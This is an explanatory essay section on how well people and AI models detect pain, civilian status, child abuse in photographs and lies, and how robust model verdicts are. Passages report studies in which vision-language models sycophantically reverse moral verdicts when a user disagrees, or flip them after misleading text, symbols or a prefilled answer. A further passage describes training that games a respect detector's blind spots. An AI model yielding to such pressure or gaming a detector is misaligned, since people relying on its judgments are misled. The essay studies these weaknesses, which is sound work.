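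Programs can do well in favourable conditions. *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, a review, lists a study of pain after surgery in which programs using head posture and the positions of points on the face scored 0.85 to 0.96. The score is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen patient in pain above one who isn't. For critically ill patients, the oncology review reports a score of 0.77 on F1, a kind of average of the share of true cases found and the share of flags that are right. This score probably describes how well the program detected movements of the face rather than pain, because the review compares it with a general tool for analysing faces.

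Patients recovering from surgery can often say how much they hurt, so researchers can check a program against their reports. For people with advanced dementia, researchers usually have to check it against an observer's ratings instead. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* lists two studies, of 40 and 34 people, that compared an early version of PainChek, a smartphone tool that analyses faces, with the Abbey Pain Scale, which a human observer fills in. PainChek also had good reliability and validity among hospital patients with dementia. But if observers overlook patients who respond to pain by going quiet and still, the tool could overlook them too and still match the observers' ratings perfectly.

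The same problem arises with animals, which can't describe their pain at all. Vets and researchers score signs such as narrowed eyes and the position of the ears, and a program can learn to reproduce those scores. A better label is whether a picture was taken before or after an operation or a painkiller, because that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the animal's face. It isn't perfect, since an anaesthetic can also change how an animal looks.

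### Combatants, civilians and people surrendering

The laws of war require the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians at all times. The parties may attack combatants, except those who are wounded, sick or surrendering, but they must spare civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires treating that person as one.

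Applying these rules often depends on what someone intends. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives several examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money remains protected from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, soldiers may lawfully attack him during the theft. The two thefts could look identical to a camera or a soldier. In another example, a man putting down his rifle to surrender may, for a moment, move in much the same way as a man about to raise his rifle to fire.

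Some signs are ambiguous even when everybody can see them. Belgium and France treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Soldiers on both sides may agree that they must not shoot someone who has surrendered but disagree about whether a man with a white flag has surrendered.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire while it finds out more. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person can. Only the last of these is an advantage in perception. The others matter because they let a robot wait for better evidence when a soldier under fire may have to decide on poor evidence, although waiting may put other people at risk.

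Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, has argued that machines can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Sensors may be able to detect that something is a person, but not that she is a civilian. The law mostly defines civilians as people who aren't combatants, which is hard to turn into a program, and soldiers apply that definition using common sense about what people are doing and why. The lack of a precise definition matters less now that programs learn from examples, and common sense is less of an obstacle because language models can draw on a good deal of information about why people do things. Neither development helps when a drone has only two seconds of blurred video, which doesn't show whether a shepherd is carrying a stick or a rifle.

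Neither argument is based on measured accuracy, and the ICRC gives no error rates for soldiers or for machines. Such rates would be hard to collect, because after an attack it may be impossible to establish what the person killed was about to do. Researchers could stage surrenders, attacks and thefts with actors, show the same footage to soldiers and to models, and count how often each would have fired on a protected person. The researchers would at least know the correct answers, though the test would leave out fear, smoke and opponents who pretend to surrender.

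The ICRC's objection is also about timing. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon does this by matching sensor readings to a general profile, so its user doesn't know in advance whom it will strike, or exactly when and where. A person can go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge the context, but it doesn't support this by comparing humans with machines. Its argument is strongest against simple profiles based on heat, shape or movement, which leave out most of what a soldier on the spot would consider.

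The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying families by the afternoon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November agreed to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

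### A father's photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked them to send pictures for a doctor to review before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a program that looks for previously unknown images of child abuse flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police investigated. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes his case and that of a father in Houston who had much the same experience within a day of him.

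Everyone involved agreed that sexual abuse of children is a grave wrong and that treating an infection is not abuse. They had to establish why someone had taken a photograph, and a photograph doesn't show that. Google trained its program on innocent pictures as well as illegal ones so that it wouldn't flag babies in the bath. That can work because most bath pictures look different from pictures of abuse, but a close-up taken for a doctor may look the same.

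According to *The New York Times*, a human moderator would have checked the pictures before Google reported them. If so, a person with the same evidence made the same mistake as the machine. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but a Google manager said the reviewers hadn't seen any rash or redness. The father had noticed swelling, which is harder for a stranger to recognise. The newspaper's reporter saw the pictures and thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

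A reviewer would have needed the nurse's request, the messages to the clinic, and the diagnosis. The Houston detective cleared the other father after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. In San Francisco, the police obtained everything in the father's Google account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google also looked further and objected to a video of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. The father thought he had probably filmed it one morning when he woke up with his wife and son. Like the original images, the video was hard to judge without context, and the family's messages to the clinic could have provided that context for the original images.

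Google sent over 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021. It isn't known how many were mistaken or how many abusive images its program missed. The digital rights group EFF cites two small reviews at other companies. LinkedIn confirmed abuse images in 31 of 75 accounts reported to European authorities, and Facebook judged that 75% of 150 reported accounts had shared images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage. Neither figure measures the accuracy of a program like Google's. LinkedIn was matching files against a database of known images. Facebook was assessing people's motives, and some of the images they shared may well have shown real abuse.

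### More context, a question, or no verdict

When the missing evidence already exists and someone only has to fetch it, a machine can have a large advantage over a person. It can compare a suspect's account with thousands of bank records, match an image against millions of known ones, or watch every bed on a ward all night. It can also add up faint signals that nobody would notice in a single statement, such as small differences in how liars and honest people choose their words.

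Gathering context can invade people's privacy, however. To clear the father in San Francisco, the police obtained his searches, messages and location history. A company that did the same for everyone its program flagged would make fewer false accusations, but it would also read a lot of innocent people's private messages. The context also has to be new, because a second opinion based on the same evidence often repeats the first one's mistake. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which adding human judgment made an accurate lie-detection program less accurate, and Google's moderator apparently did no better than Google's program.

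Asking a question creates new evidence. Loconte and colleagues report that interviews designed to make lying mentally harder led to 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. The 15-point gain came from changing what the speaker said. In the 2026 experiment with language models, swapping one theory of deception for another changed accuracy by at most eight points.

A rough calculation shows how much more you can learn by asking for evidence than by observing. Suppose you think a statement is equally likely to be a lie or the truth, and a typical judge from the 2006 review tells you it is a lie. Such a judge gives that verdict on 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so the probability of a lie rises only from 50% to about 55%. Now suppose you think a photograph is equally likely to be medical or abusive, and you ask the parent for the clinic's written request. If a genuine request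 is 50 times as likely to exist when the photograph is medical, seeing one reduces the probability of abuse from 50% to about 2%.

The parent should be asked for something that can be checked, because a guilty parent can also say that the picture was for a doctor. Google let the San Francisco father explain himself only after it had closed his account, and it rejected his appeal without giving a reason.

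In all four cases, people's main advantage is that they can investigate. A nurse can press gently on a sore hip, or give a painkiller and see whether the patient settles. A detective can ring the paediatrician. A soldier can shout an order and see whether the man drops his rifle. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the two best ways of catching a lie, and their experiment allowed neither. The machines in these studies could only classify what they were given, but that limit came from the design of the tests. A language model can ask follow-up questions, and one with access to a clinic's records could check the answers. People keep their advantage when investigating requires being in the room or having the authority to demand an answer.

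If nobody can get more evidence in time, the remaining option is to decline to judge. Whether this is better than guessing depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to referring a photograph to a trained investigator, 10 to accusing an innocent parent, and 50 to missing a case of abuse. If p is the probability that the photograph shows abuse, accusing the parent has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is lower than the loss from referral only if p is above 90%. Dismissing the case has an expected loss of 50 × p, which is lower only if p is below 2%. Everything in between should go to the investigator. These losses are invented, but almost any realistic values would leave a wide middle range in which referral is better than accusing or dismissing.

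Most of the experiments don't allow a model to decline to answer. Markowitz and Levine required their models to answer "truthful" or "deceptive", and Bian and colleagues required one of six labels for every clip. A model that could detect when it lacked enough information would score no better than one that guessed confidently. A more informative test would let both models and people decline, then report how many cases each answered and how many of those answers were right. Both numbers are necessary, since a judge who answers only the easiest cases can be right every time.

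Designers also have to specify what happens when a system declines to judge. For a weapon, declining means holding fire, which the presumption of civilian status already requires. On a hospital ward, a result of "unable to assess" should send a nurse to the bedside, because otherwise the patient is no better off than after a false negative.

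## Does accuracy hold up under unusual cases, pressure and mass use?

Most experiments on moral detection give a model each case once, in the form the researchers prepared. A model used by a hospital or an online platform will judge similar cases thousands of times, in wordings and from camera angles that nobody tested, and sometimes for people who want a particular answer. Its average test score may be a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

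Suppose two models each look through 1,000 photographs of injured people and find 950 of them. The first misses 50 people at random and would miss a different 50 next time, while the second always misses the 50 who are lying face down. If both check every photograph again, the first will have missed only two or three people both times, and the second will have missed all 50 again. The second would also do terribly at a swimming pool, where people in trouble often float face down.

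### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The questions test everyday skills such as counting, simple logic and reading text in pictures, not moral judgment. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different names, layouts or details.

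The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
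| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but they averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

Random mistakes would have produced a much lower figure. A model with a 3% chance of error on every try would get all 16 answers right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would only have to get four questions right, which would happen 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. The best models are much closer to 89%, so most of their mistakes must recur when someone asks the same question again. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from having four tries instead of one, so asking it twice would catch few of its errors.

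People had one try at one question from each family, and they got 90.8% right using only pen and paper. By the same calculation, someone with that score would get all 16 answers right between 21% and 68% of the time, depending on whether their mistakes were random or always the same. The best models may therefore be more reliable than the average person on these questions, even though the selection of questions favored people. The researchers kept a question only if some model had failed it, and kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

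Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18 models tested, classified the models' wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only three points on visual ones.

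None of these pictures tests moral detection, but the same errors could affect it. A model that gets wrong which of two men is holding a knife, or where the knife is pointing, may misjudge whether a photograph shows a threat, even if it knows a lot about threats.

A less common error, found in 8% of wrong answers, is also relevant to unusual cases. The model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail the researchers had changed, or it accepted a false premise. A moral equivalent would be a model discussing whether Heinz should steal the drug for his dying wife when, in the version it was given, the chemist offers him the drug for free.

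### Rewording a case

Rewording a scenario could reverse the verdicts of early language models, even when they had high average scores. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety* (2022), Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, to classify everyday moral scenarios. With a suitable prompt, it got 94.5% right, compared with 93.7% for experienced online workers. But the researchers found it easy to reword scenarios slightly so that a harmless act sounded bad, or a bad one sounded harmless, and GPT-3 then gave the wrong answer.

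People and GPT-3 had similar scores but made different mistakes. About 44% of the people's errors came from assuming something different about the situation, 12% from cultural differences and 11% from clicking the wrong button, which someone may do even after perceiving the case correctly. GPT-3's errors depended on how the text was worded, so they were easier to provoke on purpose.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers later tried the reworded cases on GPT-4, which got most of them right, as they report in *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*. One case it got wrong required spatial understanding. GPT-4 judged it safe to poke someone one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, which is where the eye is.

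### Misleading context and users who disagree

More recent experiments have found similar weaknesses in models that judge pictures. Liu and colleagues tried to change models' verdicts on the *MORALISE* photographs without changing the morally relevant facts. Across 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, an average of 40.3% of verdicts flipped.

| What the researchers did | Verdicts that flipped |
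|---|---|
| Put a symbol such as a tick or a cross on the picture | 12.5% |
| Wrote a misleading justification on the picture | 24.7% |
| Added a misleading justification to the text | 42.5% |
| Disagreed with the model for up to five rounds | 59.1% |
| Began the model's answer with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |

The disagreement figure is high partly because each model could change its verdict in any of five rounds. If the probability of a change were the same in every round, about 16% per round would produce the 59% total.

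A stable verdict was not always a good sign. Symbols on the picture changed only about 2% of verdicts from LLaVA 1.5, an old model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to use pictures at all. The same model changed its verdict about 91% of the time when a user disagreed. Larger models were not reliably better at resisting such pressure. Among the Gemma 3 models, the largest changed its verdict more often than the smallest (90% against 78%), while in the InternVL3 family the largest did so least often.

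Flips caused by misleading justifications are harder to judge, because some new claims should change a verdict. In one example, the researchers added that a refugee was a criminal for stealing. That doesn't make it acceptable to take refugees' children away by force and leave them without care, so a model that changes its verdict is mistaken. But the San Francisco father's explanation that his photographs were medical was also just a claim, and it was true. A model that ignored everything people told it about a picture would give consistent verdicts but often be wrong. Some of the flips caused by added text may therefore have been reasonable, though this doesn't excuse the flips caused by a tick.

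#### Disagreement without a reason

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in which the user offered no new evidence. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked thirteen models whether a picture showed something morally wrong. They then sent the picture again, said they disagreed, and asked the model to reconsider. They used 1,264 photographs from *MORALISE* and 600 generated pictures from *MM-MoralBench*, all without their accompanying text.

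On average, the models reversed 23% of their verdicts on the photographs and 33% on the generated pictures. For the five proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, the averages were 7% and 16%. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o on the photographs to 73% for a small Qwen model on the generated pictures.

That Qwen model answered "morally wrong" to every generated picture after the user disagreed. Its answers no longer depended on the picture, so its 73% is better evidence of a breakdown than of persuasion. Most of the models also did worse on the generated pictures than guessing, which would be right about half the time, so a reversal there doesn't show that a model had recognised something and then abandoned it.

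GPT-4o's low score is also misleading, because the rate counts only changes from one definite verdict to the other, and GPT-4o often stopped giving a definite verdict. It gave none for 22% of the photographs at first and for 45% after the user disagreed. Withholding a verdict is better than reversing a correct one, but someone relying on the model to identify abuse in a picture would still have had no answer.

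Giving in to a user's objection is not always bad, since the user may have noticed something in the picture that the model missed. InternVL3.5-38B abandoned 61% of its correct verdicts on the photographs, but also 72% of its mistaken ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely abandoned either. In this experiment the researchers disagreed with every verdict, so their disagreement gave no information about which verdicts were wrong, and a model did best by ignoring it. In ordinary use, the ideal response is to look again and change the verdict only if the picture supports doing so.

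Rabby and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour by discarding the conversation, having the model judge the picture again five times, and accepting a new verdict only if enough of those judgements agreed. InternVL3.5-38B's reversal rate on the photographs fell from 66% to 7%. But discarding the conversation would remove useful explanations as well as pressure, so the method suits cases where everything relevant is in the picture.

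Simple instructions helped the models that Liu and colleagues tested less. Telling a model to follow its safety policies restored 22% of the flipped verdicts, and asking it to check its own answer restored 38%.

Neither study tested people on the same pictures, and people also give in when someone keeps insisting they are wrong, so these results don't show that the models fall below the average-human standard. The newest proprietary models in either study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old. Still, the results show that two models with similar scores on unaltered pictures can behave very differently when someone argues with them.

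### Searching for the highest score

The people in these experiments tried a handful of changes, but a computer program can try millions. An objection to Katja Grace's comparison between learning values and learning faces is based on this.

Grace pointed out that systems trained on photographs learn what faces look like without leaving out the nose. Her critics replied that such a system might still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. Suppose a program keeps adjusting an image to raise the score a classifier gives it for looking like a face. It may end up with a strange pattern that scores higher than any photograph of a person. A classifier for kindness or consent might have the same problem.

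A classifier learns from a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, and it will score some of the rest far too highly because nothing in its training corrected those scores. Someone who uses it on ordinary cases will seldom come across these inputs, but a search for high-scoring inputs will lead straight to them.

Suppose a detector scores messages for kindness, and one message in a million is humiliating but gets a perfect score. Someone who checks 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A program that generates ten million messages and keeps only those with perfect scores will keep about ten of the humiliating ones. If kind messages hardly ever get a perfect score, most of the messages it keeps will be humiliating.

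Defenders of Grace's comparison replied that it was about what a system learns, not whether the system can withstand a search for its mistakes. They pointed out that when a program trained to generate faces is set to produce a highly typical one, the result is a perfectly normal human face. Critics answered that a system pursuing a goal isn't looking for something typical, just as someone who wants to write a really good essay doesn't aim for the most probable one.

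However, the defenders doubted that an intelligent agent would choose this way. Someone who wants friends wants actual friends, not whatever would most strongly trigger her sense that a person is friendly, and she would probably be suspicious of anyone who seemed too perfect.

Human judgment is also vulnerable to searches of this kind. A con artist who tries a story on hundreds of people and keeps the versions that work is slowly searching for weaknesses in their judgment. It is hard to say how human and machine judges would compare under equally thorough searches, because no one can test millions of small variations on a person.

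Whether the objection matters depends on how people use the detector. If a charity uses a model to sort ordinary photographs by whether anyone in them needs help, nobody is searching for extremes, so the model's accuracy on similar photographs is a reasonable guide to how well it will work. The objection applies when something is rewarded for getting a particular score. For example, a company might train a customer-service model to write replies that a detector classes as respectful. The training would encourage respectful replies, but also any kind of disrespect that the detector missed.

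Online abuse falls somewhere in between. People who want to insult someone may each try only a few wordings before one gets past the filter, and others may then copy it. Together, they can make a detector less accurate on this year's posts than it was on last year's.

Developers can collect the mistakes that a search exposes and train the detector on them. But someone has to recognise the mistakes first, and the people who label the data may also miss a subtly humiliating reply.

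### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

One model may judge cases for thousands of organisations, so its blind spots affect all of them, whereas a person's blind spots affect only the cases that person judges. Such reliance on one model is a form of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same system or very similar ones.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of cases of abuse. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same case only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If the reviewers are two identical copies of a model that always gives the same answer, both will miss the same 10%, and the second review will have achieved nothing. In between, the result depends on how strongly their misses are correlated:

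share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of cases that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. With m at 10% and r at 0.5, both reviewers will miss 5.5% of cases, so adding the second reviewer prevents only half as many misses as adding an independent one would.

Rob's thefts from Mrs Okafor and other clients show how this adds up over time. Suppose a different bookkeeper checks the care company's accounts each month, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking the pattern. The chance that three bookkeepers all overlook it is 0.1%. If one equally reliable model checks the accounts every month and the thefts always look much the same, the chance could be close to 10%. If the model misses the thefts at Rob's company, it will probably miss similar thefts at other care companies that use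 it. Keeping the same bookkeeper for all three months would create much the same risk at Rob's company, but not at the others.

#### Do different models fail on the same cases?

*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) compares GPT-4o's errors with people's on a test of judging mental states from pictures of eyes. GPT-4o's errors were much more consistent from one run to the next than people's were from one person to another, even when the researchers selected groups of 200 people whose accuracy matched the model's. This is to be expected. Running one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning a crowd, so 200 runs of a model shouldn't count as 200 opinions.

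Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because the models tend to fail the same questions. Kelly and colleagues found that in families of questions where at least three models made mistakes, an average of 61% of the wrong answers were on a single one of the family's four questions. If each model's failures had fallen on a random question, the figure would have been 43%. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It received 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions received 11 in total.

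The researchers had selected questions that were difficult for earlier models, which may have made shared failures more common than they would be in everyday use. Many models can also fail the same question simply because it is harder than the others in its family. On hate speech, Fasching and Lelkes found that seven leading systems often gave different verdicts on identical posts, so those systems can't all have been making the same mistakes. Neither result shows how much models' mistakes overlap on other moral categories, such as cruelty or distress.

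People share mistakes too. In Kelly and colleagues' test, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Shared mistakes about moral categories can be much more serious. A second human reviewer is little help if both reviewers are prejudiced against Roma people or expect every patient in pain to grimace.

#### Pairing people with models

A person and a model may make a better pair than two people or two models, because people and models tend to do badly on different kinds of question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, while the models did worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). Within the final set, questions that all four people had solved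 were no easier for models than those that only three had solved. Albrecht and colleagues found that people and GPT-3 went wrong for different reasons, which fits this pattern, although GPT-3 is a very old model.

For pairing to help, the person has to judge the case before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise she may just agree with it, and her misses will no longer be independent of the model's. Pairing also can't supply missing evidence, such as the nurse's request in the case of the father's photographs.

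More reviewers also mean more false alarms if a flag from any one of them is enough. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases will together flag 19% of them. Requiring both to agree would reduce that to 1%, but it would also lose every true case that either reviewer missed, which is 19% of true cases if each misses 10%. A hospital looking for patients in pain might accept the extra false alarms, since a nurse can check each one in a minute. A platform that reports parents to the police would have more reason to require agreement.
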